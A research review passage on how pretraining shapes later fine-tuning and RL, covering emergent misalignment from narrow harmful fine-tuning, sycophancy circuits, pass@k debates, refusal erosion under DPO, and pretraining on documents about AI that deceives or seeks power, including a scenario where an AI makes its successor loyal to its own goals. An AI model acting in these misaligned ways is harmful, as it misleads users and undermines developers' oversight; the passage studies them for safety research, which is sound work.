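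One explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model to represent different kinds of character, and harmful examples shift it towards a malicious one, whose views show up on every topic. To write harmful code but stay helpful elsewhere, the model would also have to learn when to switch. Askin and colleagues support this explanation with work showing that narrow harmful training moves a model more easily towards general misalignment than towards misbehaviour on one topic. They also cite several studies that link the effect to persona-like directions in the model's activations. But another study they cite links the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training, which would mean that fine-tuning removes a restraint and need not activate any character.

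A direction that researchers find in a misaligned model could be a product of the fine-tuning. To show that it existed before fine-tuning, they would have to find it in the starting model and show that the narrow training moves the model along it. Some evidence suggests that character-like directions can form early. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who traced directions for sycophancy to early in pretraining. But sycophancy is a much milder trait than the general malice in emergent misalignment, and the two might develop differently.

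Askin and colleagues' own experiments suggest that a single malicious character doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one combination at a time. An AI judge then counted answers that were coherent but harmful or untruthful. Misbehaviour spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. For instance, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring would tend to give harmful finance tutoring more often than harmful medical critiques.

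Part of this pattern could arise because some prompts leave more room for a plausible harmful answer. A question about a risky investment leaves more room than a request to summarise a passage, and the models misbehaved more on prompts that the judge had rated as leaving more room. But this doesn't easily explain why models usually misbehaved most on the task they had trained on. A model may learn a harmful way of doing that task in addition to any general change of character.

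Askin and colleagues also tested how earlier training affects the spread, using a small model that they pretrained on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, which they arbitrarily called aligned and misaligned. They trained the model to give the aligned answer in every domain, then retrained it to give the misaligned answer in just one. The switch spread further to other domains in tasks that the model had learned well, although this comparison covers only six tasks. For a hard task, it also spread further when more of the pretraining data had contained misaligned answers. The answers had no moral content, so the experiment can't show whether characters are involved.

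The update was also easy to reverse, at least in behaviour. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned language models on good answers from almost any single combination of subject and task, harmful answers fell to nearly zero on a broad set of other prompts.

### Do circuits move during fine-tuning?

The experiments with cues and boxes found many of the same heads at work before and after fine-tuning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, report much more change. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification, together with general science questions meant to preserve the models' other abilities. At intervals, they estimated how much each connection between components affected the task, and added up the changes:

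distance = Σ |effect now − effect at the start|

They found that attention circuits generally changed more than circuits in the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which other research has linked to stored facts. In Mistral-7B, the distance for attention was about twice that for MLPs when the task was to continue repeated text, and 2.5 times that for MLPs on a factual task. They conclude that attention circuits move to new components while MLP circuits stay largely in place.

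This distance can't distinguish migration from strengthening. Suppose one connection has an effect of 0.2 and another has none. The distance is 0.4 if the first rises to 0.6, which strengthens the circuit in place, but it is also 0.4 if the first falls to zero and the second rises to 0.2, which moves the circuit. The MLP circuits also changed, and on a task of choosing the right pronoun, they changed slightly more than the attention circuits.

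Circuits changed even when the researchers used only examples that Mistral had answered correctly from the start. The model's behaviour also changed, with accuracy on these examples falling by 3 to 7 percentage points. The attention circuits changed less here than in tasks the model had initially done badly, where it had more to learn.

A functional test gives better evidence that the important components differ before and after training. Some developers try to limit side effects by locating a task's circuit and training only the components in it. Chen and colleagues did this with 800 components they had located for arithmetic in the untuned model. It worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components. When they used a circuit located after ordinary fine-tuning instead, the model did clearly better on both arithmetic and the science questions. The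 untuned model's circuit was therefore a poor guide to which components would need to change. This could be true even if the original circuit kept working, since the best components to train need not be the ones that already perform the task.

Three of the same researchers develop this idea in *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026). They argue that when a task is entirely new to a model, the neurons that seem important before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that govern the task afterward. Because of the shared authorship, this is not independent support for migration, but it fits the hundred or so extra heads that Prakash and colleagues found in the arithmetic-tuned models with another method.

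Chen, Zhu and Wang also try to predict which parts fine-tuning will recruit. They first make a very small trial update, Δθ, using 1 per cent of the training data and 1 per cent of the normal step size. For each part of the network, they then estimate

E(final) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

where E is the part's effect on the task, S is the rate at which that effect changes as the weights move, and K is the number of trial-sized steps to look ahead. They don't know how far training will go, so they average over ten values of K. In their tests on Mistral-7B, choosing which parts to train in this way worked better than existing methods. If the method proves reliable, the starting network and the first steps of training already contain useful information about which mechanisms will matter at the end.

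Fine-tuning probably reuses a circuit most directly when the model already has the behaviour and only has to show it in a new format. In the box task, by contrast, arithmetic training improved the ability itself, and heads outside the original circuit contributed much of the improvement. If the model can't do a task at all, training has no complete circuit to reuse, though it may still draw on general parts such as heads that copy text.

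### What reuse means for monitoring

When a harmful behaviour can use mechanisms that pretraining has already built, the amount of fine-tuning is a poor measure of risk. In the Llama experiment, 50 steps on harmless examples were enough to bring out a strong bias. Developers would therefore need to test behaviour even after short, apparently harmless updates. They would also need to test in several formats, because testing the base model only in chat format would have missed almost all of the bias.

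Knowing the circuit doesn't necessarily make it possible to control it without side effects. Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma-2-2b's attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of its normal strength. This removed 75 per cent of the additional wrong answers that misleading suggestions caused, but also 76 per cent of the improvement that correct suggestions brought. The mechanism seems to make the model's answer depend on what the user says, whether or not it is true.

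Monitoring a circuit is also difficult because the head that attends most to the cue can change during fine-tuning. Across 15 checkpoints from five models, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this head focused on the cued letter. When they chose the head afresh at each checkpoint, the measure correlated with the bias at 0.96. When they chose it once in the base model and followed it through later checkpoints, the correlation was −0.47. The high figure mostly reflects the difference between base and tuned models, and a head may attend to a letter simply because the model is about to choose it. Even so, a developer who kept watching the original head would have seen that it tended to focus on the cued letter less often as the bias grew.

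## What reinforcement learning can reach from a given base model

Reinforcement learning (RL) depends on the starting network more directly than SFT does, because in RL the model trains on its own answers. The starting weights therefore also determine which examples it learns from, and a correct answer that it never samples can't earn a reward. SFT can train a model on solutions it would never have written, since developers supply the answers.

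### Why rare successes matter

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers usually report the average over many problems. With 64 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing any reward. A model that succeeds once in 100 has a 47 per cent chance. A test with one attempt per problem would score both models close to zero.

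Most experiments on this question use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight are right.

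A model that rarely solves any given problem can still succeed on some problems during training. If it solves each of 2,000 problems once in 10,000 tries on average, 64 attempts at each would produce a success on about 13 of them. Learning from those 13 might then make success more likely on the rest. The sampling limit therefore applies to the training set as a whole, and a model can learn to solve a problem on which it never earned a reward.

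### Amplification or new skills

RL can improve a model's first attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve with many attempts. For example, a model might solve each of 100 problems 5 per cent of the time before RL, then solve half of them 90 per cent of the time and never solve the others. Its pass@1 would rise from 5 to 45 per cent, but its pass@64 would fall from 96 to 50 per cent.

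Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that in practice RL mostly amplifies what the base model can already do. RL-trained models did better than their base models with few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up when both had many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and the range of problems that a model could solve often narrowed as RL continued. Six popular RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning.

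*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes the same pattern in a single checkpoint. After 200 steps of RL, pass@1 had risen by 2.1 percentage points, but pass@64 had fallen from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. On a test of 30 problems, that fall would amount to one problem, although the report calls the result decisive.

Pass@k can also overstate what a base model can do, because a model given many attempts may guess the right answer. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99 per cent of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successful answers, as Yue and colleagues did.

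The main reply to the amplification view is that RL can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. In a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, models first learned functions such as f and g one at a time, without examples of f(g(x)). RL then taught them the combination, and they could apply what they had learned in new settings. But Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe point out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) that the experiment started from a large pretrained model. Its pretraining text may already have taught it to combine functions, and RL may only have amplified that ability.

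Other attempts to teach composition had mixed results. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models to solve chains of small algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts if SFT had included two-part chains. Without any chains in SFT, RL brought no improvement, although the models had all the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and trained models on each skill separately. The models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. Practice on combined tasks may be more useful, since *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that it also improved the separate skills.

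### Training on problems just beyond the base model

Researchers rarely know exactly which skills a base model learned from its pretraining text. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by writing a program to generate all the data, which consisted of arithmetic word problems with a chosen number of operations. The same calculation could appear in a story about zoo animals or one about teachers in a school. A solution counted as correct only if every intermediate step and the final answer were right, which largely excluded lucky guesses.

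Researchers pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL with 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On problems from the pretraining range, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On harder problems, RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently improved pass@128, by up to 42 per cent. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

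Zhang and colleagues call the 11–14 range the model's "edge of competence". The base model still succeeded there occasionally, so RL had something to reward, but the model also had plenty left to learn. They argue this reconciles the two views. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies that found new abilities used tasks that pretraining hardly covers.

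A small change in the pretraining data also determined what RL could achieve. In another experiment, the models learned to solve long problems in one kind of story, but any pretraining problems in a second kind had only two operations. RL failed to teach the models to reason in the second kind of story when these two-operation problems made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, but succeeded even on problems with 20 operations when they made up at least 1 per cent. The RL stage was the same each time, so the different results came from the starting network. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the total data also differed.

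Zhang and colleagues then compared ways of dividing a fixed computing budget between mid-training and RL. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. The model learned to predict worked solutions in mid-training and had to find its own in RL. On problems in this range, mid-training with little or no RL worked best. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a little mid-training followed by a lot of RL was better, and combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8 per cent. These results come from very small models trained only on this kind of problem, so the best division for a full-sized model could be quite different.

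### How RL can build a shortcut

Pass@k measures whether a model can solve a problem, but not how. Abdulsalam and colleagues designed a task in which they could check every step the model took. An artificial grammar defines how to replace single letters with longer strings. For example, if b can become dff, the model can contract dff back to b. The researchers pretrained a small transformer on random sequences of expansions and contractions, then used RL to teach it to reduce a long string to a single letter. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format of the steps.

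The model had only 256 tokens for each solution. In harder problems, contracting the string one rule at a time would use too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can go directly from bae to a, skipping bc. Such a shortcut is valid because it combines two rules of the grammar, but the pretraining data contained none.

On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at single contractions. Valid combinations of successive contractions started to increase around step 5,000 and were more common than single contractions by about step 12,500. Most of the combinations the model used at the end of training had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

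Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its own successful answers. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved faster at first but then stopped improving, while with RL it continued to improve. Both methods led the model to try shortcuts, but after rejection fine-tuning many more of the shortcuts broke the rules of the grammar.

The formula for the advantage explains how GRPO could filter out invalid shortcuts. Suppose a group contains G answers, n of them successful, and a particular kind of step appears in k₊ successful answers and k₋ failed ones. Adding up the advantages of the answers that contain the step gives a total proportional to

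k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)

If a step appears in 1 of 4 successful answers and 6 of 12 failed ones, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning still trains the model to imitate the one successful answer that contains it.

The shortcuts also depended on the arrangement of the pretraining data. When contractions were rare in pretraining, RL never reliably produced shortcuts. When contractions were more frequent, shortcuts appeared earlier and more often, but more contractions also occurred in succession. To separate these effects, one model was pretrained with more contractions overall but without as many in succession. RL was then no better at producing shortcuts than after pretraining with fewer contractions. The model apparently needed practice with sequences of contractions before RL could compress them.

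Much of the difficulty came from the token limit, so the base model might have solved some of the same problems step by step with more tokens. RL taught the model a shorter procedure, but that doesn't show that the base model could not solve the problems under any conditions.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying Boolean circuits. They replaced the names of logical operations with unfamiliar tokens and used SFT to teach the model to remove one operation at a time. After SFT, the model rarely solved problems that were too long for this method, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that it had neither seen demonstrated nor needed during training. However, Qwen's pretraining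 data probably included Boolean algebra, so the model may have recognised familiar rules despite the new tokens.

### When knowing every part isn't enough

Qu proposes predicting the effect of RL from two measurements of the starting model. One is how often it produces a complete correct solution. The other is how reliably it carries out each necessary step when the prompt says which step to do. Because one weak step can spoil a solution, Qu scores this second measure by the least reliable step. The two measurements define three regimes:

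- **Amplification:** the model knows the steps and sometimes produces full solutions, so RL can make those solutions more common.
- **Composition-limited:** the model knows the steps but rarely or never combines them correctly.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks at least one step and almost never produces a full solution, so it probably needs other training first.

To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Three small language models learned to perform both operations almost perfectly. Some versions also trained on 100 or 300 examples that mixed the operations in sequences of two to four steps. Qu then gave every version the same RL training and tested it on 150 new sequences.

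| Model | Mixed examples before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% | 18% | 45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% | 89% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55% | 63% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5% | 7% | 31% |
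| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19% | 53% | 87% |

Without mixed examples, two of the three models gained nothing from RL, although they knew both operations. They seem to have been unable to switch from one operation to the other. Small errors at each step can't explain the failure, because a four-step sequence would succeed about 96 per cent of the time if each step were 99 per cent reliable.

Gemma improved without mixed examples, although it too had scored zero on the test problems. Qu found that, before RL, Gemma could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for learning to start.

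Other results weaken the case for measuring the steps separately. Some models first learned only to move the digit, then trained on 300 mixed examples. They still scored almost zero when asked only to add 3, yet RL raised their pass@1 on full sequences from below 1 per cent to between 17 and 40 per cent. Evidently they could add 3 within a sequence. Qu accepts that the experiment doesn't show that measuring steps improves on predictions made from full solutions alone. The models were also small and the steps unusually simple and well defined, whereas a real mathematical problem can have many solutions made of different steps.

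### Getting from no reward to some reward

If a model never produces a complete solution, developers can reward partial ones. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried this with programming puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen programs written in it. In one family of puzzles, a program must accept any tape that contains a given pattern. Qwen3-4B solved none of these, even with 128 attempts at each.

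Ordinary GRPO failed because no program passed all its tests, so Sun and colleagues based the reward on the share of tests each program passed. A program that passed six of ten tests now received a higher reward than one that passed three, so the answers in a group had different advantages. This has the same effect as adding an easier intermediate term to a function with a large leap. After about 100 steps, the partial reward stopped helping, and the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of programs passed, and then success rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.

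Easier puzzles could replace partial rewards if they taught something relevant. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two families of intermediate puzzles of similar difficulty. One family required recognising patterns in the tape, and the other required reading the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. RL then taught the model to solve nearly all the target puzzles if it had trained on the pattern puzzles, but its success rate stayed low if it had trained on the number puzzles. This agrees with the theory of curricula for parities, in which early training helps only if it reveals variables that the later function also uses.

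Partial rewards don't always work. On a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, the model learned to pass a few more tests but never wrote a complete solution.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It practised features such as gravity and moving containers separately. It then solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems with certain new combinations of features, compared with almost none before RL. This is much better than the results in *OMEGA*, perhaps because a programmer can often combine two features by joining two pieces of code. The model still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding motion that repeats perfectly.

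### Problems that stay unsolved despite rewards

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that a model may fail to learn a problem even when it samples correct answers. They trained three small language models on mathematics problems and examined those that a model initially solved less than 10 per cent of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model earned at least one reward on it during training but still solved it less than 10 per cent of the time at the end. To reduce noise, they counted only problems that met this definition in each of three separate runs.

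| Model | Hard problems it learned | Unlearnable | Never earned a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26% | 30% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 32% | 22% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14% | 17% | 47% |

The remaining problems didn't fall consistently into one group across the runs.

A lack of rewards didn't seem to cause the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems. The gap remained even after saving correct answers and reusing them so that each group of eight answers contained exactly one correct answer for every problem. It also remained after increasing the group size to 64, loosening the limits on how far each update could move the model, or using SFT on correct answers from another source.

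Many of the rewarded answers contained bad reasoning. One solution to a geometry problem made several serious mistakes and still arrived at the right volume. Chen and colleagues also calculated the gradient that correct answers to each problem would produce. Gradients from the unlearnable problems had little in common with those from other problems, so learning to solve other problems was unlikely to help with these. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models represent the unlearnable problems badly. Lucky guesses could also account for some of the dissimilarity, since answers that share no sound method wouldn't push the weights in a consistent direction, but they don't explain why SFT on properly worked solutions also failed.

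A curriculum of related problems didn't help much either. The team used GPT-5 to write similar problems and to break the originals into parts. The model easily learned to solve the parts, but hardly got better at the originals. Training only on easy and learnable problems also didn't improve its reasoning on the unlearnable ones.

Mid-training looks more promising. Llama models trained on an extra 20 billion tokens had more similar gradients across problems than the original Llama model. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether RL could then teach these models the unlearnable problems, so the benefit is still a hypothesis.

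### Starting RL during pretraining

Developers normally apply RL after pretraining and SFT, which makes it hard to tell which effects come from RL itself. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens. To separate the stages, they took checkpoints along the way and tried RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL on each.

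RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2 to 18 per cent. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL, even though the model had never trained on worked solutions to the practice problems. But with some random seeds, early runs failed to improve, and the 18 per cent figure excludes them.

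The earlier stages also affected whether RL seemed to amplify or expand the model's abilities. RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT, RL still improved pass@1 but slightly reduced pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL mainly refined them. The amplification other researchers observed may therefore come partly from the usual practice of running SFT before RL.

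This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. With only 32 attempts, RL could have improved results by making rare solutions more common, and the base model might catch up if given 1,000. The base model also needed eight worked examples in its prompt because it couldn't reliably follow the question format. RL rewarded correct formatting, so some of the gain may have come from learning the format.

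On harder competition problems, RL alone was less effective, and what the model had already learned mattered more than its size. A larger model, with 4 billion weights, started with better scores but gained no more from RL than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gains from RL.

### What the dispute turns on

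Whether RL has added a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. A standard language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually produce every possible answer, and RL could never add a new one. The claim that the base model already had an ability is therefore useful only if the number of attempts is stated. Bansal and colleagues compared models at up to 32 attempts, and Zhang and colleagues at up to 128. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the base model 1,024 attempts and the RL-trained model only 16, so their comparison is stronger evidence that RL changed what the model could do in practice.

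Researchers also disagree about what counts as new. The grammar model's shortcuts combine rules that it already knew, so they could count as either a new procedure or a more efficient use of those rules. A stricter definition would require a method that isn't a combination of known steps, and these experiments provide little evidence that RL can produce one.

RL may add little to a model that has finished SFT but much more to an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The amplification view seems most accurate for tasks that pretraining or SFT covered well. There is good evidence that RL can also teach a model to combine known skills in new ways, but the clearest cases come from small models and artificial tasks.

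### Forecasting what further training will bring out

A model's success with many attempts (pass@k) often predicts its performance after RL better than its success with one (pass@1). Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that, among checkpoints of robot-control models with similar pass@1, those with higher pass@k gained more from RL. But pass@k didn't rank all checkpoints correctly, because the result for much earlier ones could depend on the task and the amount of further training.

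Choosing the checkpoint that scores best before RL can be a mistake. *PriFT* (2026) compared several kinds of SFT and found that one produced a better model than ordinary SFT, but that model then improved less during RL. Qu cites a study by Kang and colleagues in which a high score after SFT was sometimes followed by a lower final score.

A model that starts RL ahead can also stay ahead without gaining more from RL. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with extra mid-training started RL about two percentage points ahead of one without it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. It was still ahead after 20 steps, but neither model had improved much. A run this short, with one seed, can't show whether mid-training made RL more effective, according to the paper.

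A score of zero is weak evidence that RL will fail. Suppose a model succeeds on average once in 50,000 attempts. A test with 100 problems and 128 attempts at each would produce no correct answers about 77 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues' RL runs used 768 answers per step, so 450 steps would produce about seven successes. Testing only held-out problems can also mislead, as Gemma's six solvable training problems show. A forecaster would therefore need to sample from the problems that RL will actually use, and to consider whether developers could add partial rewards, a suitable curriculum or more mid-training.

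The same reasoning applies to abilities that developers don't want. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, ordinary testing will probably miss it, but RL that rewards such answers could make them common.

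## Pretraining choices that outlast safety training

Ordinary testing can miss rare harmful answers and how easily further training could undo a model's good behavior. Two models may refuse harmful requests equally often, but one may stop refusing much sooner when developers train both on something else. Similarly, the balanced and lopsided two-weight networks computed the same function, but one learned a new function far faster. In 2026, several teams looked for such hidden differences in language models by varying the pretraining data and keeping the later training the same.

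### The forked-run design

In a forked run, researchers copy one checkpoint, train each copy on different data for a while, and then train all the copies identically:

shared checkpoint → different data for each copy → the same SFT → the same DPO or RL

The copies share their starting weights, their earlier data and all their later training, so any difference between them at the end must come from the data in the middle or from chance. Researchers can estimate the role of chance by repeating the run with several seeds. The design also saves compute, because one long pretraining run supplies the starting point for many copies.

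To test the effect of order as well, researchers need two copies that receive the same data in opposite orders.

### Six copies of one model

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of OLMo-2-1B after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each copy then trained on 500 million tokens, about 1 per cent of what the model had already seen, from a single source:

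- general web text;
- web text selected with a different filter;
- mathematical web pages;
- synthetic educational text;
- normative discourse, such as documents about how AI should behave and surveys of people's values;
- safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

All six copies went through supervised fine-tuning on the same 100,000 examples, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. They then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) on 60,000 preference pairs that favoured helpful answers. DPO didn't target refusal, so any drop in refusals was a side effect.

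Lu and colleagues call this loss refusal erosion. If R is the percentage of harmful prompts that a copy refuses,

erosion = R after SFT − R after DPO

protection = erosion of the web copy − erosion of this copy

Comparing losses matters because a copy could finish with a high refusal rate simply by starting with one. Here the safety copy started slightly lower, refusing 88.2 per cent of harmful prompts after SFT compared with 89.5 per cent for the web copy. The two also scored within about a point of each other on general ability and on following instructions. The same DPO then affected them differently:

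| Test of refusal | Points lost by the web copy | Points lost by the safety copy | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web copy ended up refusing about 57 per cent of harmful prompts and the safety copy about 64 per cent. Two thirds of the average protection comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe prompts, but the safety copy lost less on all three tests.

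Copies trained on filtered web text or mathematics gained no protection. Normative discourse gave almost none, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the safety copy probably didn't benefit just from seeing phrases such as "I cannot". The partial protection from synthetic educational text is harder to explain. After DPO, that copy's refusal rate didn't differ significantly from the safety copy's, so something other than safety content can help. Even ordinary web text helped a little, since a copy that skipped the extra 500 million tokens lost 37.8 points.

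The six copies differed slightly after SFT. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between the safety copy and any other, but they had only three seeds per copy. A joint test of all six gave F = 3.3, slightly above the usual 5 per cent threshold of about 3.1. This doesn't undermine the main comparison, because the safety copy began at a small disadvantage. A more serious limitation is that the seeds varied SFT, DPO and evaluation but not the 500-million-token stage under study, so the error estimates leave out chance differences from that stage.

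### Putting the safety text last

To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on 500 million tokens of filtered web text and 500 million of safety text. In the copy that received the safety text last, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points under DPO. In the copy that received it first, refusal fell by 35.9 points, no better than in copies that had seen no safety text. Because both copies saw the same data, the difference is direct evidence that order matters.

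In this test, "first" means only 500 million tokens earlier. Larger training steps may explain how so little web text could cancel an effect that survived SFT and partly survived DPO. The step size in the pretraining stage was nearly four times that in SFT and about 150 times that in DPO, so the web text probably changed the model much more than either later stage did.

### Other updates and another model

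The difference between the web and safety copies also appeared under RL. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train both copies on two arithmetic tasks unrelated to harmful requests. On the first, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both copies improved from near zero to about 59 per cent accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and only 6.1 in the safety copy. On the second, they again learned equally well, but refusal fell by 18.2 points in the web copy and 10.5 in the safety copy.

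In Pythia-1B, which is from a different model family, the web copy lost 25.3 points under DPO and the safety copy lost 10.5. This comparison is harder to interpret because the safety copy started 4.7 points lower and so had less refusal to lose. But it finished about 10 points higher, which a lower start can't explain.

The researchers don't know what makes the refusals last. They checked whether DPO had changed the safety copy less, but in the one seed they examined, the weights of both copies changed by about the same amount. The copies also didn't clearly separate along a direction in the activations that other researchers have linked to refusal.

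The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and its average score on four tests of general ability was 0.9 points lower. A classifier that judged the harmfulness of the answers found at most a weak difference between the copies. So the safety text preserved the habit of refusing, but there is little evidence that it made the model's answers safer. The main measure counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten phrases appeared in the first 300 characters. This is crude, but a trained classifier agreed with it on 97 to 99 per cent of answers, so answers wrongly counted as refusals don't explain the result.

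### How much text does it take?

The protection faded when Lu and colleagues made the copies later in pretraining and kept the extra stage at 500 million tokens:

| Tokens before the extra stage | Extra stage as a share of these | Average protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

These figures include some test prompts that also appeared in the safety text, so the first figure is slightly higher than the 8.2 points above. The middle result varied so much between seeds that it could easily be zero. Shrinking the extra stage also weakened the effect. With the original 49-billion-token checkpoint, an extra stage of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none.

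Lu and colleagues conclude that the share of training devoted to safety text determines the strength of the effect. If so, a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text. That is comparable to a mid-training stage, but more than 180 times the 219 million tokens of distinct safety text the team had. The later checkpoints also differed in other ways. After DPO, both copies of the 4-trillion-token model still refused over 99 per cent of AdvBench prompts, which left almost no room for safety text to help on that test.

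### Text about how AI systems behave

The internet contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and a model that learns to predict this text might come to expect an AI assistant to behave that way. To test this in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. For two of the models, they added artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the data. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and misbehaved in the other's.

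They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but the team wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

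| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook results show that the good examples taught the model more than the answers to particular questions, while the bad examples had no effect beyond the situations they covered.

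All four models then went through identical SFT and DPO. On the article questions, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. The difference due to pretraining was smaller than before this training but still large.

This doesn't show that pretraining is generally a better place than post-training to correct such behaviour. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests. The test concerned deception and power-seeking, and post-training examples aimed at these might have closed much of the gap. The models also only had to choose between two written options, which is far easier than behaving well over a long task, and they were too weak for more realistic tests.

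### When bad examples leave a model better off

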